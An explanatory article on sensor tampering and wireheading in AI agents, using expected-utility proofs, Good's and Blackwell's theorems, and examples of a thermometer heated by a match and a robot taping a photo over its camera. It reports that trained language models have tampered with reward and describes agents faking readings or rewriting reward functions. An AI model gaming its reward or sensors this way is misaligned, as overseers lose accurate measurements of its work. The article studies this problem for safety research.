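# Why an agent that values real outcomes loses by tampering with its own sensors

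## Agents, sensors and what a utility function is about

Sensor tampering is any action by which an agent changes how its sensors respond to the world without improving the part of the world that the sensors are there to measure. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a trained neural network that operates a computer. The topic comes up in artificial intelligence because designers often train such systems on a reward, a number that a program or a person computes from measurements. A system that can alter the measurements can get the reward without doing the work, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that trained language models have tampered with their reward at low rates in an artificial setup. An agent has a reason to fake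 a measurement if its goal is the measurement itself. But if its goal is a state of the world, and it keeps track of how reliable each sensor is, it gains nothing by faking a measurement and can deprive itself of information it needs.

Two heating controllers with the same equipment may act differently because they have different goals. Suppose each can either run a boiler, which burns fuel and warms the room, or hold a lit match to the thermometer on the wall, which raises the reading within seconds but leaves the room as cold as before. If a controller's goal is a high reading, the match is the better choice because it is quicker and uses less fuel. A controller whose goal is a warm room gains nothing from the match, and while it burns, the controller can't tell from the thermometer whether the room needs heating.

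### Expected utility, readings and beliefs

Decision theory gives "the better choice" an exact meaning. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, U(x)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The theory does not require outcomes to be pleasures or anything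 else that happens inside the agent. For example, someone can prefer to die rather than let their child die, which is a preference about a world they will not be alive to perceive.

The hidden state is the part of the world that matters to an agent but that it cannot see directly. For the warm-room controller, this is the temperature of the room. The controller instead gets a reading from a sensor. A sensor model gives the probability of each reading for each hidden state and each condition of the sensor. Suppose, for simplicity, that the room is either warm or cold and the thermometer reads either high or low. An untouched thermometer reads high with probability 0.9 in a warm room and 0.1 in a cold one. A thermometer with a match under it reads high with probability 1 in both. Sensor reliability is how closely the readings follow the hidden state under the sensor model, so the untouched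 thermometer has good reliability and the heated one has none.

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. After a reading, Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the controller starts with a belief of 0.5 that the room is warm. A high reading from the untouched thermometer gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for warm and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for cold, which rescales to a belief of 0.9 that the room is warm. With a match under the bulb, a high reading is certain in either state, so the belief stays at 0.5. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a person who sees milk in the fridge learns that it is there, but not if they are looking at a picture of milk held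 in front of their eyes.

The thermometer still works when the match heats it, because it correctly reports the temperature of its own bulb, but that temperature no longer tracks the room's. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that a camera with a photograph stuck in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it. They therefore define tampering by how readings relate to the features of the world that the task is about. They count only changes that go beyond the intended range, since a robot also changes what its camera shows when it turns its head. In the heating example, the hidden state is the temperature of the room, and the hot air around the bulb is part of the sensor's condition.

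The standard formal setting for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, the agent receives a reading $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$, and it earns a utility $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent aims at the largest expected total of utility over time, usually with later amounts discounted. Its belief $b$ changes after every step by Bayes' rule:

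$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts where the action has taken the world, the factor $O$ corrects that prediction using the reading, and the denominator rescales the result. Because $O$ depends on the action, the formula can account for the match's effect on the reading. When the match is lit, $O$ for a high reading is 1 for every state, so it cancels with the denominator and leaves the controller with the prediction it made before the reading.

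### Scoring outcomes and scoring readings

In this decision process $R$ takes the hidden state as its input. A system trained by reinforcement learning, the method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, is often in a different position. Its reward arrives as a signal, which makes the reward one more reading. The 2016 paper by Everitt and Hutter puts the two cases next to each other for an agent that acts once. Write $B$ for the agent's probabilities and $r$ for the reward it observes. An agent with a reading-based utility function, one that scores the readings themselves, picks the action with the highest

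$$V_{\text{reading}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\; r$$

while an agent with an outcome-based utility function $u$, one that scores what happens in the world, picks the action with the highest

$$V_{\text{outcome}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\; u(s)$$

In the reading-based formula, the state matters only as a cause of $r$, so any state that produces a high $r$ will do, including one in which the agent has rewired the source of $r$. The outcome-based formula does not contain $r$, though over several steps readings still serve as evidence for choosing later actions. A sufficiently capable reading-based chess program would therefore make its sensors report a win, while an outcome-based one would try to reach a winning position on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a device that offers a person the most pleasant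 delusions but cuts them off from the real world. The reading-based agent would use such a device, but the outcome-based agent would not.

Designers nearly always care about outcomes, even when they give the agent a sensor reading to maximize. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a designer who wants an apricot on a plate and a human observer who presses a reward button on seeing one there. The agent could make fake apricots, seize the button, alter the link between the button and the signal the agent receives, or take over the reward channel. Each of these would produce the reward without the apricot the designer wanted.

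But how can an agent score a state that it cannot see? Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and readings, and then computes utility from the model. Where several hidden histories $z$ are compatible with the visible history $h$, it weights the utility of each by its probability under the learned model $q$:

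$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

People often judge the state of things they cannot currently see. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard is confident that they are in the kitchen, infers from the silence that they are resting, and concludes that they are reasonably happy. False images in a television film don't distort Hibbard's beliefs about the real world, because a viewer who knows that films are make-believe uses the images to update only beliefs about the story.

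This is the sense in which a utility function "models sensor reliability", though the phrase is a little misleading because the function scores outcomes such as warm rooms or happy dogs and has no term for sensors. Reliability enters through the sensor model, which determines how much each reading changes the agent's probabilities. The designer therefore doesn't need to add a bonus for accurate sensors, and a bonus could do harm by leading the agent to spend fuel or money on accuracy it had no use for. The framework of Kaelbling and colleagues doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and a better reading is worth exactly as much as the better actions it leads to.

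Computing utility from beliefs raises the question of whether the agent can profit by faking beliefs instead of readings. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that their agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing" that things are going well. They reply that the belief comes from a correct model of how the world changes and how readings arise, so it gives the true probabilities, and the utility computed from it is the true expectation. A controller with such a model cannot use the match to convince itself that the room is warm, because the model includes the match's effect. This argument depends on the model being correct. A short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), accepts the dependence and remarks that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to come to harm. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot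 themselves while drying their hair. That is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that is right about nearly everything else can still be wrong about one thermometer.

### Reward tampering and its relatives

The terms for these failures overlap considerably. The broadest is reward hacking, or specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies whenever an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It distinguishes cases where the reward signal itself is flawed from cases where bugs or gaps in the environment let the agent bypass the challenge, though the border between them is fuzzy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical example of a flawed signal, in which a language model learns to write long explanations because the reward model, a second network that grades its answers, associates length with quality. The language model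 does well by a bad standard without interfering with anything. DeepMind (2020) accordingly attributes such behaviour to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter divide reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes its reward, and reward tampering, where it changes that process. Their example of reward-function tampering is a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and special tiles set how much reward each object brings. The designer wants only diamonds. An agent that maximises the reward it observes uses the tiles to make both objects worth +1 and then collects both.

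Input tampering feeds the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The match example is also input tampering if a program computes the controller's reward from the thermometer. Everitt and Hutter note that even a reading-based agent may hesitate to tamper with a sensor it shares with the reward function, because it may need that sensor to navigate. It loses this reason to hesitate if the reward function has its own sensor. They also describe feedback tampering, in which the agent manipulates the person whose judgments train the reward function. The distinction between tampering with the function and tampering with its input is still in use, for instance in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental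 goals* (2025).

The term "wireheading" is older and looser. It comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their own brains. Writers on AI now use it for almost any short cut to reward, including the delusion box, an imagined device with which an agent rewrites its own readings. Stuart Armstrong tries to define it more precisely in *Defining AI wireheading*. Under his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing its goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that was meant to measure progress towards the goal and afterwards fails to. Armstrong's test case is an AI that has the task of raising air pressure. If it builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air, it wireheads, just as the controller with the match does. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide,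 the result is dreadful, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading because the barometers still read correctly. The boundary is not sharp, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet. An outcome-based agent does not need the boundary, because it scores a dome of any size by its effect on the atmosphere.

### The claim

The central claim is about agents with outcome-based utility that tamper with their own readings. It covers input tampering and the cases of wireheading that run through a sensor. It does not cover reward-function tampering, which needs a different argument because the agent changes what it will pursue later, not what it sees. It also does not cover reward gaming, which doesn't require tampering with sensors. An agent whose utility really is atmospheric pressure might well choose the carbon dioxide and leave every barometer intact.

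An agent that values real outcomes cannot raise its expected utility by tampering with its own sensors, provided that its sensor model is accurate and a few further conditions hold. Tampering lowers its expected utility when the lost information would have improved a decision.

The heating controller shows both parts in numbers. Suppose a warm room is worth 10 and a cold one 0, and the boiler costs 2 in fuel and always warms the room. The room starts out warm with probability 0.5 and stays as it is if the boiler is off. With an untouched thermometer, the controller leaves the boiler off after a high reading (9 against 8) and runs it after a low one (8 against 1). Both readings are equally likely, so its expected utility is 8.5. With the match lit, its belief that the room is warm stays at 0.5. Running the boiler is then worth 8 and leaving it off is worth 5, so the controller always runs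 it and gets 8. Lighting the match therefore lowers its expected utility by 0.5, even if the match is free. If fuel costs 0.5 instead of 2, running the boiler is worth 9.5 and is the best choice after either reading. The thermometer then doesn't affect any decision, so lighting a free match doesn't change the expected utility. At the original fuel price, a controller that values a high reading at 10, instead of a warm room, would get 7 on average from running the boiler and 10 from lighting the match.

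## The proof that tampering with one's own sensors cannot raise expected utility

The heating controller lost 0.5 by lighting its match, but one example with chosen numbers doesn't prove anything about other sensors or goals. The general proof takes two steps, both using only elementary probability. First, an agent that understands its sensor expects its belief, averaged over the readings it might get, to equal its current belief, so it can't plan to become more optimistic by arranging for good readings. Second, the agent could do anything with the original signal that it could do with a faked one.

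Suppose a warehouse robot has to decide whether to ship a crate immediately or repair it first. The crate is intact with probability 0.7. Shipping it immediately is worth 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is damaged, while repairing it first is worth 0.6 in either case. Before choosing, the robot sees a camera picture that shows the crate's true condition with probability 0.9, whether the crate is intact or damaged. The robot could also tape a photograph of an intact crate over the lens. The hidden state is the crate's actual condition, and the reading is the condition the picture shows, "intact" or "damaged".

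Without a camera, the robot should ship, since shipping has an expected utility of 0.7 and repairing has 0.6. The expected utility of shipping always equals the probability the robot assigns to the crate being intact, so the robot ships when that probability is above 0.6 and repairs when it is below.

### A faked reading is no news

Write $b(s)$ for the agent's present belief in hidden state $s$, and $P(o \mid s)$ for the sensor model, the probability of reading $o$ in that state. After reading $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

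$$b_o(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\, b(s)}{P(o)}, \qquad P(o) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\, b(s)$$

Now average the new beliefs over all the readings the agent might get, weighting each by its probability:

$$\sum_o P(o)\, b_o(s) = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)$$

The factor $P(o)$ cancels. The last equality holds because some reading must occur in every state, so the probabilities $P(o \mid s)$ add up to 1 over all readings $o$. The expected later belief therefore equals the present belief.

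For the crate, the camera shows "intact" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the robot's belief then rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955. It shows "damaged" with probability 0.34, and the belief then falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7, the robot's starting belief. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, calls this the martingale property of beliefs. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. The property is also called conservation of expected evidence, as in the title of the online essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

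With the photograph over the lens, the camera shows "intact" with probability 1 whatever the state of the crate. Since only one reading is possible, the average belief over readings is the belief after that reading, which must equal 0.7. The robot therefore learns nothing about the crate from seeing "intact".

The same constraint applies to milder forms of faking. Suppose the robot fits a device that replaces half of all "damaged" pictures with the photograph, and that it can't tell afterwards which pictures were replaced. It now sees "intact" more often, with probability 0.83 instead of 0.66, but an "intact" picture raises its belief only to about 0.80 instead of 0.955.

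Real agents do not always learn by receiving a clear reading and applying Bayes' rule to it. Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the averaging result requires only that the agent regard the coming change of belief as learning. This means that, on the supposition that its later probability for some claim will be $x$, its present probability for that claim is also $x$. A robot fails this requirement if it expects to assign a claim probability 0.955 after looking at its own photograph, but now thinks the claim would be true only 70% of the time in such cases.

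This result about beliefs does not settle what the robot should do, but it does imply that changing the sensor cannot raise the expected utility of a fixed action. That expected utility is a weighted sum of the agent's beliefs, so its average over possible readings is the same with any sensor. A robot that always ships has an expected utility of 0.7 whether its camera is good, bad or taped. A sensor can therefore be worth something only if the agent acts differently after different readings.

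### Imitating the faked signal with the original

If the agent picks the best action after each reading, the expected utility of acting with a signal $P$ is

$$V(P) = \sum_o P(o)\, \max_a \sum_s b_o(s)\, u(a,s) = \sum_o \max_a F(a,o)$$

where $F(a,o) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\, b(s)\, u(a,s)$ is what action $a$ contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the reading is $o$. The crate has two actions and two readings, so there are four such numbers:

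| | Camera shows "intact" | Camera shows "damaged" | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Repair | 0.396 | 0.204 | 0.60 |

A robot with a working camera can take the larger number in each column. It ships after "intact" and repairs after "damaged", for an expected utility of 0.63 + 0.204 = 0.834. A robot with a taped camera can't tell the columns apart, so it has to choose one row for both, and the better row gives 0.70. The tape lowers its expected utility by 0.134. This difference is the untouched camera's value of information, which *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) defines as the best expected payoff with the signal minus the best expected payoff without it.

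The general argument uses the idea of a garbling. A signal $P'$ is a garbling of $P$ if someone who sees only the readings of $P$ could produce it by adding noise:

$$P'(o' \mid s) = \sum_o g(o' \mid o)\, P(o \mid s)$$

Here $g(o' \mid o)$ is the probability of outputting $o'$ when the original reading is $o$. It must not depend on the hidden state, because otherwise the noise would act as a second sensor. The photograph is an extreme garbling that turns both readings into "intact" with probability 1. Other garblings include the device that replaces half the "damaged" pictures and a layer of dust that makes the camera err at random more often.

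Suppose now that an agent has some policy for the garbled signal, a rule that gives the probability $\alpha'(a \mid o')$ of taking action $a$ after reading $o'$. An agent with the original signal can copy it. It takes its reading $o$, draws a pretend reading $o'$ with probabilities $g(o' \mid o)$, and then does what the policy prescribes for $o'$. This amounts to following the policy

$$\alpha(a \mid o) = \sum_{o'} \alpha'(a \mid o')\, g(o' \mid o)$$

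In every hidden state, the copying agent takes each action with the same probability as the agent it copies, so the two have the same expected utility for any utility function over actions and states. Copying is one of the policies available to an agent with the original signal, so that agent's best policy is worth at least as much as the best policy with the garbled signal: $V(P) \ge V(P')$. *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) gives this argument in one line by regrouping three random steps (world to reading, reading to garbled reading, garbled reading to action).

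The robot can reproduce the effect of a fully taped camera by ignoring the picture and shipping every time. To reproduce the effect of the half-faked camera, it would toss a coin whenever the picture shows "damaged" and treat the picture as "intact" on heads. No sensible robot would let a coin toss override the picture this way, which is why the garbled signal is usually worse.

The same result also follows directly from the numbers $F(a,o)$:

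$$V(P') = \sum_{o'} \max_a \sum_o g(o' \mid o)\, F(a,o) \;\le\; \sum_{o'} \sum_o g(o' \mid o)\, \max_a F(a,o) = V(P)$$

On the left, the agent must choose one action for a mixture of original readings, while on the right it can choose the best action for each reading.

Two other agents do tape the lens. One has the same outcome-based utility but goes on trusting the camera as before. It foresees that the picture will show "intact" and that it will then be 95.5% sure the crate is intact, so it expects to get about 0.955 by shipping. That is more than the 0.834 it can expect from an untouched camera, so it tapes the lens, but on average it gets only 0.70. Its error is to use what it knows about the tape to predict the picture but not to discount it. An agent that knew nothing about what the tape does would expect 0.834 either way and would have no reason to use it. The other agent has a reading-based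 utility, which is 1 when the picture shows an intact crate. Taping the lens is no mistake for this agent, because it can expect 0.66 if it leaves the crate and the camera alone and gets the full 1 with the tape.

| Agent | What it expects | What it gets on average, by its own utility |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based, camera untouched | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| Outcome-based, lens taped, allows for the tape | 0.70 | 0.70 |
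| Outcome-based, lens taped, trusts the picture as before | about 0.955 | 0.70 |
| Reading-based, lens taped | 1 | 1 |

### Good's theorem on free evidence

If the agent fakes its sensor readings completely, the claim is an instance of an older result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent which maximizes expected utility never does worse, in its own expectation, by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem Good was answering to a challenge by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse can work out one probability of winning from the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another from everything they know, including that fact. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence.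 Good answered that the bettor can expect to make more money by using it.

The proof rests on an inequality between sums and maxima. For any numbers $f(j,k)$, where $j$ stands for an act and $k$ for a result of looking,

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side applies to the agent that looks first, which may choose a different act for each result. The right side applies to the agent that doesn't look, which has to choose one act for all of them. In the crate example, the first agent chooses column by column, and the second chooses a whole row. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the two sides to national tax policy. If a government could give each of the fifty US states whichever tax regime produced the highest total income there, the country's total income would be at least as high as under the best single regime.

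Versions of the proof predate Good's. As Torsell recounts, Leonard Savage had one in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had written another in two unpublished manuscript pages, which Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Ramsey's version plots the best achievable expected utility against the agent's belief. The curve never bends downwards, because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. For the crate, the curve is flat at 0.6 until the belief reaches 0.6, then rises with the belief. A signal splits the present belief into several later ones with the same average, and the expected utility of acting on the signal lies on the straight line that joins the corresponding points of the curve. The line between the points at beliefs 0.206 and 0.955 has a height of 0.834 at belief 0.7, where the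 curve's height is 0.70.

The evidence does not have to be good for any of this to hold. In another of Ahmed and Salow's examples, a tipster forecasts whether the racehorse Red Rum will win, and someone who may bet a dollar at even odds can hear the forecast for free. Let $x$ be the listener's probability of a win if the tipster forecasts one, and $y$ the probability if the tipster forecasts a loss. Listening is worth

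$$P(\text{forecast win})\,\max(2x-1,\,0) + P(\text{forecast loss})\,\max(2y-1,\,0)$$

which is never less than the value of betting or abstaining without the tip. The tipster may be useless, or even wrong more often than right. What the listener needs is an opinion about the tipster's reliability, and here that opinion is the pair of numbers $x$ and $y$. An outcome-based agent is in the same position with respect to its sensors.

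### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared evidence with no evidence at all. Much tampering is partial, though, and then the comparison is between two signals of which both carry some information. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out the general theory of such comparisons around 1950. In its modern form, Blackwell's theorem is that three statements about a pair of signals $P$ and $P'$ are equivalent:

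1. $P'$ is a garbling of $P$.
2. Any way of matching actions to hidden states, with whatever probabilities, that an agent can bring about with $P'$, it can also bring about with $P$.
3. Every agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well with $P$ as with $P'$, whatever its prior belief and whatever its utility function.

The imitation argument proves that the first statement implies the second and that the second implies the third. The claim about tampering uses only this direction, which is the easy one to prove.

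The converse is harder to prove. To derive the first statement from the second, Demuynck gives the agent a set of actions in which each action names a reading of $P'$. An agent that sees $P'$ can name its readings correctly, so by the second statement an agent that sees only $P$ can produce the same names with the same probabilities in every state. The rule it uses to do this is a garbling. To derive the second statement from the third, suppose that some pattern of actions is possible with $P'$ but not with $P$. The patterns possible with $P$ form a closed convex set, so a plane separates this set from that pattern, and the plane's coefficients can serve as a utility function. An agent with that utility function does better with $P'$ than with $P$, which contradicts the third statement.

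*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved that a signal is at least as useful as any garbling of it, but proved the converse only for two hidden states and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credited S. Sherman and Charles Stein with the equivalence for signals that have finitely many readings, gave a new proof and removed that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) refined the result by holding the prior belief and the set of actions fixed and varying only the utility function.

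Garbling usually cannot be undone. Flipping each reading with probability 0.375 turns a camera that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 60% of the time, but no processing of the 60% camera's readings can turn it into the 90% one. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with computer code, tests this on two invented sensors. A program searches for a garbling that turns the better sensor into the worse one and finds one with an error of about five billionths. In the other direction, the smallest error it can reach is 0.144.

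The converse limits which changes to a sensor the claim can cover, because if a change is not a garbling, some outcome-based agent would welcome it. Suppose the robot can adjust its camera so that it never mistakes an intact crate for a damaged one but catches only 60% of the damaged ones. The adjusted camera is worth 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.808 to the robot, which is less than 0.834, so the robot leaves the camera alone. But if a repair were worth 0.1 instead of 0.6, the robot would ship even after the original camera showed "damaged", and would get 0.70. The adjusted camera would give it 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.718, because a "damaged" picture would now be conclusive. Neither camera is a garbling of the other, and Kim and Obara point out that this is true of many pairs of signals. It would be odd to call such an adjustment tampering, though, since the robot is tuning its sensor to its task.

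Most agents have more than one sensor and act more than once. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that if one signal is a garbling of another, it remains a garbling when the agent adds the same further signal to both, provided that the further signal's errors are independent of theirs. An extra sensor can make the loss from tampering much smaller. With two 90% cameras whose errors are independent, the robot repairs only when both show "damaged", and gets 0.843. Taping one camera lowers this to 0.834, a loss of 0.009, and taping both lowers it to 0.70. For agents that act repeatedly, *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends the theorem to information that arrives over time. The imitation works as before, except that the copying agent garbles each reading as it arrives and has to keep track of the pretend readings it has already drawn.

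### What reliability is worth, and when tampering costs nothing

The loss from tampering depends on how good the sensor was to begin with. Let the camera be right with probability $q$, for both intact and damaged crates. A robot that ships after "intact" and repairs after "damaged" gets $0.7q$ from shipping. It repairs with probability $0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$, and each repair is worth 0.6, so in total it gets

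$$0.7q + 0.6\,(0.7 - 0.4q) = 0.42 + 0.46q$$

Ignoring the camera and always shipping gives an expected utility of 0.70. Acting on the camera is better only if $0.42 + 0.46q > 0.70$, so $q$ must exceed about 0.61. A camera that is right 55% of the time carries some information, since a "damaged" picture lowers the robot's belief from 0.7 to about 0.66. But that is still above 0.6, so the robot ships anyway. It could tape over or smash this camera without lowering its expected utility.

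Above the threshold, each additional percentage point of reliability raises expected utility by 0.0046 per crate. Cleaning the lens so that $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.041, so the robot will clean it if the cleaning itself lowers utility by less than that. An outcome-based agent thus has a motive to maintain its sensors, and the motive comes entirely from what happens to the crates. The motive is also limited. A perfect camera yields an expected utility of 0.88 per crate, only 0.18 more than having no information, so the robot would never give up more than 0.18 per crate for information of any quality. It would give up nothing to improve a camera's reliability from 50% to 60%.

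Swapping the camera's two labels makes it wrong 90% of the time. If the robot knows about the swap, it reads "damaged" as "intact" and the reverse, and still gets 0.834. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Information Costs*, state the general rule that relabelling a signal's readings leaves it exactly as informative, because a second relabelling undoes the first. If the robot doesn't know about the swap, it ships mostly damaged crates and repairs mostly intact ones, and gets 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.466, far less than it would get with no camera.

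Free tampering causes a loss exactly when the garbling sometimes turns several possible original readings into the same faked reading and no single action is best after all of them. This follows from the inequality between $V(P')$ and $V(P)$. For each faked reading, the two sides are equal if some action maximizes $F(a,o)$ for every original reading $o$ that could lie behind it. Otherwise the $V(P')$ side is smaller. Swapping the labels merges no readings, so the robot loses nothing. Taping the 55% camera merges two readings, but shipping is best after both, so the robot again loses nothing. Taping the 90% camera causes a loss because it merges a reading after which shipping is best with one after which repair is best. Partial faking of that camera causes a proportional part of the full loss. If the robot's device replaces a fraction $t$ of the "damaged" pictures, the robot loses $0.134t$,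 which is 0.067 when it replaces half of them.

The literature sometimes states the condition for a strict gain from evidence slightly too strongly. Torsell describes the gain as strict unless the set of best acts is the same for every possible result, but there is also no gain if the sets differ and share at least one act. At the exact threshold, $q = 0.28/0.46$, shipping is the only best act after "intact", while shipping and repairing tie after "damaged". The camera is therefore worth nothing, because the robot can ship after both readings without losing expected utility.

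### The conditions

The proof holds for an agent and an act of tampering that meet six conditions:

1. The agent's utility depends on outcomes and not on readings.
2. The tampering affects outcomes only through the agent's later choices.
3. The agent's model registers the tampering, so that the agent knows how its readings will depend on the hidden state afterwards.
4. The faked signal is a garbling of the original one.
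5. The agent will later update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose by the same utility function as now.
6. Nobody else reacts to the readings.

The robot that is paid for pictures breaks the first condition, and the robot that trusts its own photograph breaks the third.

The second condition is easy to overlook because Good wrote about observations, which leave the world as it is, whereas tampering is a physical act that can have side effects. Skyrms illustrates the problem with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. A tamperer could instead benefit from a side effect, for instance if the tape also sealed a leak that was dripping on the crate. The robot might then do well to apply the tape, though it would do better still to apply it somewhere other than the lens. Harmful side effects and the price of the tape only make tampering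 worse, so the condition has to exclude only beneficial side effects.

*Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations* (Pruss, 2026) works out what the condition requires. Someone about to bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel can start the engine and look at the gauge, but starting the engine burns fuel and may make the bet a losing one. To exclude such cases, Pruss compares three options: not running an experiment, running it without learning the result, and running it and learning the result. If the experiment itself changes nothing that matters, the first two options are worth the same. If learning the result changes neither the result nor the payoffs, Good's theorem makes the third option at least as good as the second. If both conditions hold, running the experiment and learning the result is at least as good as not running it.

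The same reasoning applies to the camera. The additional option is for the robot to leave the lens alone and garble the pictures after receiving them. This is worth the same as taping the lens, provided the tape has no effect on the crate. By the imitation argument, it is worth no more than using the pictures properly. Pruss worries that the additional option may not always exist, because in some interpretations of quantum mechanics nobody can perform a measurement without observing its result, and leaves open whether this difficulty is merely technical. It does not arise for the robot, because the robot can always disregard a picture.

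The fifth condition is that the agent expects its future self to update correctly and choose the best available act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make them update on the opposite of whatever they observe, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst available act. Neither should want more evidence. Ahmed and Salow likewise regard the agent's confidence that it will go on reasoning as a Bayesian as essential to Good's proof. The robot must therefore expect to ship and repair crates for the same reasons tomorrow as today. If it expected a software update to make it repair every crate that looked intact and scrap every crate that looked damaged, it might well tape over the lens. If a scrapped crate is worth nothing, the robot would get 0.396 with the camera working and 0.6 with the lens taped, because it would then repair every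 crate.

The sixth condition fails when other people or machines also see the camera's pictures. If a customer sees them and pays in advance for any crate that looks intact, a robot that values the payment has a reason to fake the pictures. Doing so deceives the customer but deprives the robot of information. Others can react even before the agent reads the sensor. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases in which someone predicts whether an agent will look and arranges the payoffs accordingly, so that the agent does better by not looking.

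## Formal models of agents that fool themselves and agents that do not

The warehouse robot knows from the start how its camera works and what tape over the lens would do to the picture. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered agents that must learn from experience how their world works. In some worlds, these agents will discover that they can rewrite their own readings. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent pursuing rewards, goals or correct predictions would then fake its readings, while an agent pursuing knowledge would mostly leave them alone. A year later, Hibbard replied with an agent that also learns about its world from scratch but computes its utility from what it has learned, so it gains nothing by faking its readings.

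### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model their agents on AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats every computer program that could be producing its readings as a hypothesis about the world. A program $q$ of $|q|$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. After each reading, the agent discards the programs that would have output something else. No computer could carry out this calculation in full. Ring and Orseau use such agents anyway because they want to know what the best strategy is, and only an agent with unlimited computing power is guaranteed to find it.

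Write $h$ for the history of actions and readings so far, and $\rho(h)$ for the total weight of the programs that fit it. The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest value $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao), \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha)$$

The formula on the left averages over the readings $o$ that might follow the action. The formula on the right adds the utility $u(h)$ at a given moment, multiplied by the weight $w$ that an agent planning at time $t$ gives to that moment, to the value of the best next action. Ring and Orseau's agents all use these two formulas and differ only in their choice of $u$ and $w$.

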